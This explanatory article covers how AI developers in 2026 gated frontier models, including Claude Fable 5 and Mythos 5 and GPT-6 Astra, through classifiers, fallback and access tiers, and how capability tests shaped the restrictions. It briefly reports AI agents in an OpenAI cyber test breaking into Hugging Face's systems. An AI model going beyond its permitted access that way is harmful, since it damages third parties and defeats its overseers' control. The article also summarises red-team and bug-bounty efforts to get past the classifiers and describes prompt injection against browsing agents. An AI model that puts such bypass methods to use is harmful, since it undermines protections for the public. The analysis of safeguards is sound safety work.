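# Feature gating and access tiers: releasing an AI model in part

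## What it means to release a model in part

A developer releases an AI model in part when it puts the model on sale but withholds some of its capabilities from most or all users. Anthropic, an American company, did this on 9 June 2026, when it sold a single set of weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a model) as two products. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 was open only to vetted organisations, beginning with the members of Project Glasswing, a scheme Anthropic had started in April to give defenders of critical software early use of its strongest model. Both products cost $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic attributed the difference between them to safeguards in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A Fable 5 user who asked about hacking or virology would usually get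 an answer from an older, weaker model, while a Glasswing partner who asked Mythos 5 about hacking would get an answer from the new model itself.

Other launches have followed the same pattern. OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic split its release the same way again, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

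### Tests, thresholds and system cards

Developers usually hold something back because of a capability test, an evaluation of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as develop software exploits or help make a biological weapon. Axios reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the kernel, or core, of Windows. In another test in the June launch, Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and checked the answers against unpublished laboratory data. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had trained them for the task. Gene therapists need that skill, but so would somebody designing a dangerous virus, so a developer can't decide how to respond from the score alone.

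A threshold is a level of dangerous capability that a developer writes down in advance, promising certain protections if a model reaches it. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for help with making known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It also admitted that the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still routed most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry questions to an older model. The partial release let the company act on its doubt about CB-2, even though the threshold itself could only be crossed or not crossed.

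A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of two older documents, the datasheet for datasets and the model card. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. For most outsiders, it is the only detailed account of the test results. It describes the model as it was at launch, with corrections added later.

Given results like these, a simple choice between releasing and withholding a model works badly. Withholding it does harm too, because defenders lose a useful tool. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that about 150 organisations received the April preview of Mythos, and that users had since found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Full release would have given attackers the same tool. The danger is concentrated in a small part of the model's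 use. By Anthropic's own early count, more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions never touched a blocked subject. A developer that can only release or withhold the whole model must weigh the interests of nearly all its customers against the risk from a few requests, and will presumably be tempted to treat an ambiguous test result as a pass.

### From levels of release to kinds of access

Researchers had tried to replace the two-way choice with a finer scale well before 2026. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorted systems published from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

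| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps not even know that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system at each step of a planned schedule | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Send requests through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect other software to the model on the developer's servers, and sometimes adapt it | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its first release |
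| Downloadable | Run a copy of the weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Copy, inspect and change every component | BigScience's BLOOM |

With each step down the table, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, and the developer has a harder time controlling misuse. The biggest change comes when people can download the model. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor and limit people's use of it and cut them off, but someone with a copy of the weights can remove the content filters. Solaiman cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose makers planned to offer hosted access first and release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Partial release in the 2026 sense therefore depends on keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

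Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are both available over an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program call another), so both belong on the same level of Solaiman's six-level framework. The framework also distinguishes gated access for a selected group from public access for all, which separates the users of Mythos 5 from the users of Fable 5. But it has no level for a model that is open to the public on most subjects and closed on three or four. Solaiman discusses content filters elsewhere, among the controls that a developer can add to a release.

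*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring access instead of release. The paper uses "release" to mean whether a component, such as the weights, is available. "Access" covers everything else people need to use that component, and it has three axes.

Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to use a model. Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Anthropic never released the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it charged $3 per million input tokens, so the closed model was more accessible to a researcher with a small budget.

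Technical usability is whether people can operate the system. It depends on factors such as whether there is a chat window or an API, whether users can fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose), and whether rules restrict access by age or country. A good chat window lets people without technical training, including malicious ones, use a model.

Utility is what people can get out of the capabilities they reach. It depends on which languages the model handles, whether it accepts images, and how long a text it can read or write. Here too, the same feature helps both legitimate and malicious users, since longer outputs are useful to novelists and to disinformation campaigns.

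This scheme for partial release is useful because it splits one decision into many. A developer can keep access to the weights unchanged and still change who can do what by altering an interface, a length limit or a list of countries. Solaiman and colleagues also consider scale separately. With more users, more people benefit, more may do harm, and supervision becomes harder. The scheme still fits Fable 5 imperfectly, because its three axes exclude performance on particular tasks, and blocking cybersecurity questions in effect lowers that performance deliberately.

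### Four kinds of gate

A gate is any restriction that withholds part of a released model's capability from some or all users. Gates differ in what they act on.

A feature gate limits what the product does by blocking a modality (such as images or sound), a tool, an interface or a subject area. Fable 5's blocks on cybersecurity and biology are feature gates. They use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and stop those in a restricted area. A blocked request then goes to an older, weaker model instead of being refused, which is called fallback. Each block can be removed separately. For example, Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place.

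An access tier grants access according to who the user is. Each tier is a class of users, defined by vetting, who get more access than the class below. The Glasswing partners, who have access to Mythos 5, are one such class. A trusted access programme lets users apply to join a tier by proving their identity and purpose. In June, Anthropic promised one for cybersecurity organisations, though its head of product management, Diane Penn, told Axios that there was no clear timeline.

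Developers also restrict the interface or the volume of use. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 only as a hosted product and added an API with a rate limit seven months later. A common way to limit the rate is a token bucket, which gives each user an allowance that refills at a fixed pace. Each request uses some of the allowance, and a user who runs out must wait. Such a limit doesn't prevent a single harmful request, but it slows down someone who needs to make thousands of them.

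The last kind is a label, "preview" (or "beta" or "experimental"), for a product offered before its developer calls it finished. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Glasswing partners received in April, carried the label in its name, but vetting limited who could use it. The label itself does not block requests or exclude users, so strictly speaking it is hardly a gate. It belongs with the other kinds because a developer that sells a preview is telling customers that the terms are provisional.

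### What is not a gate

Models also refuse requests because their developers trained them to. This kind of refusal is in the weights, so it applies to every user, and the developer can remove it only by further training, which, as Solaiman notes of such methods, produces a new model. A gate is outside the weights, so the developer can open it for one customer and keep it closed for another. News reports can easily miss this distinction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a headline that matches what a Fable 5 customer experiences but is false of the weights, which are the same as those of Mythos 5. A customer who got past the classifiers would have access to the cyber capabilities.

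Gates can also change quickly. At launch, iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* described a covert safeguard in Fable 5 that made the model less useful to people building rival frontier systems. Two days later, Anthropic amended the system card, and the safeguard now passed such requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards did.

A price also keeps people out, but it lets in anyone with the money, whatever they intend. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, so price doesn't separate their users. Anthropic did plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on 23 June and charge usage credits for it, and iTnews reports a limit of $2,000 a day on redeeming those credits. This resembles a gate on volume, but whether it is one depends on what would make the developer lift the restriction. Anthropic's condition was enough computing capacity for the subscriptions and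 a better classifier for the block on biology.

A harder case arises when people use a free image tool to make sexual pictures of real women, and the company responds by limiting the tool to paying subscribers. Calling this a safety measure is partly justified. Solaiman and colleagues observe that cost can deter malicious users and that accounts help a company monitor them, and a payment card ties an account to a person more firmly than an email address does. But the company doesn't ask subscribers why they want the tool, and an abuser who pays gets the same tool as before. The company also earns money from the restriction, which gives it a reason to keep the fee after the abuse has stopped.

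The fee is a gate by the definition above, because it withholds a feature from some users in response to harm, but it is not an access tier, because the company has not vetted anyone. The fee offers some protection if the company uses the payment details to find and ban abusers. Otherwise, the company has mostly raised its price. The company introduced the restriction in response to abuse rather than a capability test, so this is not an example of testing changing what a company releases.

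### Two answers about what gates do

Whether testing does change what companies ship is the main dispute about partial release, and there are two plain answers to it.

On one view, gates let a developer act on capability tests without stopping the launch. If a test finds a dangerous skill, the developer can limit that skill to people who will use it well and sell the rest of the model more widely. Developers then act on bad results more often, because they give up less by doing so. The history of Mythos gives this view some support. In April Anthropic said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, and it kept the model from the public for two months while it worked on them.

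The rival view is that gates postpone the danger. The restricted launch gets the tests, the system card and the attention. Expansion decisions, which later loosen a gate by adding users, adding features or weakening a block, get less review although they let in most of the risk. Exposure, the amount of use through which a capability could cause harm, can be measured in user-days (users multiplied by days). Suppose 150 organisations, each with 20 people, have an unblocked model for 60 days. That makes 180,000 user-days. If the developer then removes the block for five million people, the next 60 days add 300 million. These figures are invented, but with any similar ones the careful first decision covers less than a thousandth of the exposure. The measure is crude because it counts a day's use by a bank's security team the same as a day's use by a thief. Correcting for that would strengthen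 the point, because vetting should leave fewer thieves in the early group.

Both sides can quote Anthropic's announcement. The company wrote that it wanted to narrow the biology block as soon as possible and keep adding Mythos 5 partners, in consultation with the US government, but it named no test for either step. Penn, in remarks to *Wired* that Jacobs quotes, called the split between the two products "the best product choice for users". That description fits a safety decision, but a company would say the same of a commercial one. Solaiman and colleagues list competitive pressure towards faster deployment, wider access and less friction among the things that make a released system hard to manage, and all three pressures favour looser restrictions.

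The first view is more plausible if the restrictions match particular test results, so that a different score would have meant a different product, and if access widens only after someone has retested the model under the wider conditions. It is also more plausible if the blocks withstand attempts to break them. The second view is more plausible if developers expand access on a set date, or after a rival's launch, without new tests. The delay would still have been useful in that case, since defenders can patch software while they wait, but the test would have done little except delay wider access. The most informative comparison is between what a developer published before the restricted launch and what it published before each expansion, set against the user-days that each decision added.

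## Turning a test result into a restriction

A developer gets from a capability test to a gate in four steps. It tests the model with the safeguards off, compares the results with its written thresholds, decides what to withhold and from whom, and tests the model again with the gate on. In the main cases of 2026, the outcome depended at least as much on judgement as on the comparison with thresholds.

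### From a score to a gate

Testers switch the safeguards off because, if a model refuses to write an exploit, they can't tell whether it could have written one. The experts who probed Mythos 5 for Anthropic therefore worked mostly with a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the training that makes Claude decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's thresholds, calls for testing a similar version with the best tools and settings available. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since people keep finding better ways to use the model.

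At OpenAI and Anthropic, people decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI sets score levels for its automated tests in advance, which suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, which can find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it didn't, or ask for a deeper study. The committee's finding takes the scores into account, but under OpenAI's framework it also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's top management then accepts or rejects its advice. At Anthropic, specialists write up the results, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

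To choose the scope of a gate, OpenAI's staff are supposed to list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm, pick safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether they work. Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't be able to get the dangerous skill out of the model, which supports a feature gate, or that the people who get the skill won't misuse it, which supports an access tier. The committee should keep its recommendations as targeted as it can while still reducing the risk.

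The developer then has to test whether the gate works. Anthropic did this for hacking with ExploitBench, a test that gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a working exploit. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 earned 10.44 flags on average, and for more than half of the flaws it ran code of its own choosing. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, by which time the model may already have done some useful work. Anthropic also tested the gate with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns per task and could start again when blocked. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

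### Mythos 5 and the biology thresholds

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differ in both the user and the weapon. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon of catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

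Anthropic ran three sets of automated tests for CB-1 and two for CB-2. It had defined a score for each set that it would consider notable.

| Test | Threshold | Score considered notable | Mythos 5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that gene-synthesis companies' screening would miss | CB-1 | Success for all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | 2 of 10 |
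| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above it on both prediction and design |
| Predicting whether altered viral shells assemble | CB-2 | Better by reasoning alone than ESM-2, a specialised protein model | Better |

Mythos 5's CB-1 scores were mixed. It fell just short on one planning task and well short on the DNA test, so a rule requiring a notable score on every test would have left it below the threshold. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 anyway. It explained that expert testing, and the model's strength compared with earlier ones it had been unable to clear, would put Mythos 5 in that class unless compelling evidence pointed the other way. In effect, the CB-1 protections now apply by default. They include classifiers that block a narrow set of questions about known weapons, and Anthropic had already applied them to its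 other recent frontier models. The written threshold did determine whether this narrow block applied, but Anthropic treated the threshold as met as much by default as by measurement.

CB-2 was harder, and the strongest piece of evidence for it came from a tabletop exercise, a planning contest on paper. Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with one language-model expert each and gave every pair 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting crops against an imaginary engineered strain of the fungus that causes rice blast. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on rice blast or its fungus. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

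Anthropic read this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading, but six teams provide only weak evidence. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken both of the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The graders also marked plans rather than experimental results.

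The result of the viral-shell test was subtler than the launch announcement conveyed. The models had to predict how likely each of 1,000 altered shells was to assemble, and they could submit their predictions only once. Anthropic ran versions of the test in which the models had no outside help, could use ESM-2, or could train their own tool on three datasets. Some of that data concerned a different type of the same virus and could mislead the models. Opus 4.8 and other earlier Claude models did worse when they had the misleading data, while Mythos 5's performance stayed steady, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

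However, Anthropic reports that every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat ESM-2, including Opus 4.8, which answers the biology questions that the classifiers block for Fable 5 users. So the score that Anthropic had defined as notable can't have been the basis for the restriction, because it didn't separate Mythos 5 from the model that replaces it. Anthropic also describes the skill as necessary but insufficient for designing new viral shells, and shell assembly is only a first step towards predicting how a virus behaves in the body.

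Other results suggested that Mythos 5 did not meet CB-2. In one trial, five teams of three people used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Expert testers found that the model combined and extended published knowledge well but rarely produced a new approach. It would also carry out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, and it expected the model to perform worse in real research than on tests.

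Anthropic put the model below CB-2 but close to the border, and called the judgment "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up an expert weapons team and might already replace world-class specialists in a few areas. Under the thresholds alone, the narrow block on known weapons would have been enough, but Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it was no longer certain of this, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore had Opus 4.8 answer most questions about biology and chemistry. The block was that broad because Anthropic accepted an imprecise classifier in order to release Fable 5 quickly.

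Anthropic therefore imposed the broad block on judgement, even though the comparison with the written threshold had not called for it. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the last of the four steps is missing from the public record. The system card describes attacks on the hacking safeguards at length, but its chapter on chemical and biological risks, where Anthropic was less sure of the danger, contains no results with the new biology block switched on. It gives only Anthropic's view that the block significantly reduces the risk.

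### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skills. In June, it attributed the decision to a "step-change in autonomous vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The figures it published then compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, a later model that Anthropic sold to everyone. The two were close at reproducing known flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly exploit them. Given a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8 per cent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. On CyberGym, a test in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 per cent.

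No written threshold seems to have forced the restriction. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations alone and develops new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1, and Mythos 5 matched or beat Mythos Preview across the company's own cyber tests, so Mythos Preview could hardly have been in Tier 2 by the same standard. (The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found the two similar, although only Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system.) Anthropic saw a large jump in capability and decided that its existing safeguards weren't good enough for a general release.

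A written threshold mattered most in the case of GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, OpenAI rates cyber capability as High or Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level.

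The evidence for the rating came from both benchmarks and experts. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen material about the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws made public between June and August. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. These attacks come much closer to what the threshold describes than a benchmark score does. But the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described two such targets, so its experts had to judge how far the result would generalise.

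The framework was stricter about Critical models than the eventual launch suggests. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had no such standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It hadn't finished the update when Astra arrived. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way.

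In the meantime, OpenAI slowed down. On 7 August it paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in some training and reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. But some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. By 1 September OpenAI had restarted the large run and declared the safeguards sufficient for release, and it launched Astra on 3 September.

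Whether this honoured the commitment depends on how strictly one reads it. A strict reader would say that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had published a Critical standard. A lenient reader would answer that the company only suspected a Critical rating on 7 August, and that its new controls were the standard, written as the need arose. OpenAI did say on 1 September that the safeguards had to stop malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But an outsider couldn't use these aims to check whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework also left OpenAI to write the standard that would allow it to resume development.

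At launch, OpenAI sold Astra widely but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to add members of one tier of its Daybreak programme later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could have their code reviewed for security but could not get exploits. Part of that limit comes from training the model to refuse, rather than from gating access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber help, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the threshold, OpenAI had to protect the model before releasing it, but the committee and management chose the form of protection and judged it sufficient.

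### Did the tests do the work?

A developer can publish an alarming test result alongside a restriction it would have imposed anyway. Four checks help show whether the result led to the restriction. The result should come before the decision, a less alarming result should have led to a wider release, the restriction should cover the hazard tested, and the result should explain the restriction better than other motives do.

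Astra has the best record on timing. OpenAI published its suspicion nearly four weeks before the launch, when outsiders could still hold it to account for what it did next. Anthropic says the jump in Mythos Preview's hacking skill led to the restriction, which is the right order, but it gave this account after the fact. For the biology block, the results and the restriction appeared on the same day, so outsiders can't tell when Anthropic made the decision. Its procedure starts with testing, though, and nothing suggests that Anthropic departed from it.

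It is harder to know what a lower score would have changed. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which have modest hacking skills, to the general public between April and June, but limited the stronger Mythos Preview to a few partners. This is close to a natural experiment, because the same company made these decisions within a few weeks. Astra can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. With the same rating, Astra would presumably have reached customers sooner and with fewer limits on advanced cyber work, but it would still have had a gate, since OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse at High too.

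The link between test results and restrictions is less clear for the biology block. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, yet only Mythos 5 got the broad block. The reason must be in the detailed results, such as the tabletop exercise and the steadier performance on the viral-shell test. So the tests do seem to have changed the product. But Anthropic had never written down which results would lead to a broad block or which would have spared Fable 5 from one, so nobody can say how much weaker the model would have had to be to avoid it.

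A gate that closely fits the hazard found in a test is good evidence that the test shaped it, and Astra again does best on this measure. OpenAI found that the model could build exploits, and it withheld that capability. The fit isn't perfect, though. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of those interruptions come from a monitor that watches for unauthorised actions by the model, a separate hazard that OpenAI also tested.

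The restriction on Mythos Preview was far wider than the hazard. Anthropic had found a danger in hacking but withheld the entire model, including for uses such as accounting and translation. This makes sense if it had no reliable way to separate hacking from other uses, and Anthropic did say that general release would have to wait for new safeguards. The biology block is too wide because it catches ordinary questions from students and pharmacists, as Anthropic more or less concedes. It is also too narrow, because CB-2 is about well-resourced teams and blocking customers' questions doesn't prevent theft. Anthropic thinks a determined state would have a significant chance of getting at the unblocked biology skills, for example by stealing the weights.

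Scarce computing power is the most plausible rival explanation for the April restriction. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Mythos 5 does, which suggests that it was expensive to run, and in June Anthropic was still rationing Fable 5 on its subscription plans for lack of capacity. A shortage would explain why the company wanted few users, but not why it chose defenders of critical software, who were not obviously the customers who would pay most. A shortage doesn't explain the biology block either, because all the classifiers together diverted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and could have saved little computing power.

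Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive for the restrictions. Calling your own product too dangerous to sell flatters it, and Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, since agents running one of its cyber tests had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and said that the new security requirements had delayed its research. Both claims are OpenAI's own, but a company that only wanted attention could have got it with less expense and delay. The break-in makes the motive for the August pause in training harder to judge, because OpenAI attributed the pause partly to that incident. It explains the limit on exploit-building less well, because Astra was not involved in the break-in.

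Another gate in the June launch fails the checks. Fable 5 diverts requests that would help people build rival frontier models. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research and found the model well below its own engineers, so no alarming result preceded the restriction. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up less careful developers, and admits it is unsure how serious this risk is. That may well be sincere, but a wish to protect its lead over competitors would explain the gate equally well.

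### When a gate makes the test matter less

If a developer always has a gate available, it may stop caring exactly what the tests show. Anthropic comes close to saying this in its description of how it assesses risk. When its existing protections already keep the risk low, the company may go into less detail on whether a model really passed a threshold, because the question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk".

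CB-1 is an example. Anthropic reused its older automated tests, got mixed scores, and applied the same protections as before. Better scores would not have changed the protections, and worse ones probably wouldn't have either. OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking before Astra, writing in a post on cyber resilience that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. A company that assumes the result can prepare its safeguards early, but it has less reason to spend money on testing the assumption.

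This matters because a gate doesn't remove the capability behind it. If attackers break the classifiers or steal the weights, the harm depends on how capable the model is. An official deciding how urgently to respond would want a precise answer, but the developer may have only a cautious assumption. A gate also makes it easier for a developer to avoid an awkward finding. Anthropic could feel more comfortable leaving Mythos 5 just below CB-2 because it was blocking most biology questions anyway. Nothing shows that it reasoned this way, but any developer with a borderline score will face the temptation.

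The reply is that assuming the worst is the safer error. A developer that treats a model as dangerous without proof protects the public from a threat that may not exist, with some inconvenience to legitimate users. It can then concentrate on testing the gate, which the public's safety now depends on. Anthropic took this approach to hacking. By 5 June, people in its public bug bounty had made about 100,000 attempts to get past a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8. They had found two ways to get a single task through, but no general bypass.

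Anthropic also analyzed CB-2, the threshold that was still in doubt, at greater length than usual. It published the evidence on both sides, including evidence that made its own conclusion look fragile. Having the gate available seems to have helped, since the company could admit its doubt and still launch.

That reply is convincing as long as the restriction stays in place. Once the developer gives more people access, it needs to know how dangerous the capability is in their hands. OpenAI's framework does treat a significant change in how it deploys a model as a possible reason for a new assessment. But if the company assumed an answer to the original question, it will have no careful measurement from the launch to build on, and it will have to do that work while customers wait.

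## Withholding a capability inside a model that is on sale

A developer can withhold a capability from a model that is on sale by leaving out a tool, delaying an interface, blocking a subject area, or sending some requests to a weaker model. Leaving something out takes little work and is hard to get round, but every user loses the feature. Blocking or diverting requests affects far fewer people, but it depends on software that recognises dangerous requests and sometimes makes mistakes.

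### Leaving out a tool or an interface

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with memory switched off, which lets ChatGPT carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next when it is on. The agent browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and OpenAI was worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. An agent without memory has less private information to leak in such an attack.

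A gate like this takes very little work to build, and users can't persuade the model to bypass it because the tool isn't there. But it applies to every user and purpose, so even someone who wanted the agent to remember a food allergy lost the memory feature. It also works only when the danger comes from a separate tool. Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws with the same understanding of code that makes it useful to ordinary programmers, so Anthropic had no hacking tool to remove.

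Delaying API access limits how people can use a model without changing what the model can do. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, through its own products but held back the API. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber capability, and the company wrote at launch that it was working to enable API access safely. An API lets an outsider connect the model to a program that sends thousands of requests automatically. Anthropic notes that participants in its bug bounty couldn't use highly automated attacks because they had no API access. The delay mostly hurts companies that want to build the model into their own software. A patient attacker with an ordinary account can still ask for anything that another user can.

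A developer can also put a restricted model behind an interface that does only one job. Claude Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. In September 2026, Anthropic was running it on Mythos 5.1 and offering it to every Claude Enterprise customer, although only vetted users could use Mythos 5.1 directly. Customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws but can't give it other hacking tasks. They also can't use it for defensive work that the product's designers didn't plan for.

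### One request through Fable 5

Classifiers let a developer leave every tool and interface available and restrict only certain subjects. The developer has to define those subjects, collect examples to train the classifier, and run it on everything customers send. It also has to decide whether to refuse the requests the classifier catches or use fallback.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to turn a known bug in a software library into a working exploit. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal computations, screens all traffic for signs of hacking. If it flags the conversation, a second classifier, itself a language model, examines the conversation and decides whether to block the request, taking the probe's result into account. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra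 weight to long tasks that the model carries out alone, because these make widespread abuse possible. The two stages presumably save money, since only suspicious conversations need the more expensive check.

What the programmer sees next depends on how they reached the model. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically, and the user sees a notice of which model the request went to. The Messages API, which other companies use to connect their software to Claude, blocks the request by default and returns a refusal with a category that explains it. The software's developer can write code to try another model, or can opt in to having Anthropic's servers do so, in which case the response records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always divert the request, and customers can't change this.

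The API default gives developers control, which they may well want because a company might prefer an error to an answer from a model it hasn't tested. But if the company forgets to set up fallback, its product can stop working whenever a customer raises a restricted subject. API customers still had to configure fallback themselves in November 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version of the model.

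Diverting a request is only as safe as the model that receives it. At launch, Anthropic's apps diverted requests to the most recent Opus model. By November, Anthropic was sending cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5, although it was already selling Opus 5.5, probably because newer Opus models were acquiring the skills that the gate was meant to withhold. On a protein-design test that Anthropic reports, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 per cent, while Mythos 5.2, the restricted model at the time, scored 85.1 per cent. A developer that relies on fallback therefore has to keep an old model running or put gates on the new one as well.

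### The four restricted areas

Besides the narrow block on known weapons, Fable 5 had new classifiers for four wider areas.

| Area | What the classifiers catch | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploit-building and other steps in an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it, even when defenders do the same work | The model makes attacks easier and cheaper |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests on either subject | Well-resourced attackers might use the model for dangerous research |
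| Distillation | Large-scale attempts to extract the model's abilities in order to train a competing model | Near-frontier abilities could spread without safeguards |
| Frontier AI development | Work such as building the systems that train large models, or designing AI chips | Rivals could build equally risky systems without matching safeguards |

The restricted areas vary greatly in scope. Anthropic estimated that its restriction on frontier AI development would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, while the biology and chemistry gate covered most of both fields.

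The restriction on frontier AI development was also the one that Anthropic initially hid. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported an immediate backlash, including from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the restriction visible.

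Anthropic was right to replace its hidden gate with a visible diversion, even if the change also helps people probing the classifiers, who can't easily tell when a hidden gate has stopped them. A researcher caught by a hidden gate by mistake would take the spoiled answer for the model's best work and might build on it. Somebody comparing models would record a false result. A visible diversion lets both know to look elsewhere.

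### Keeping records for 30 days

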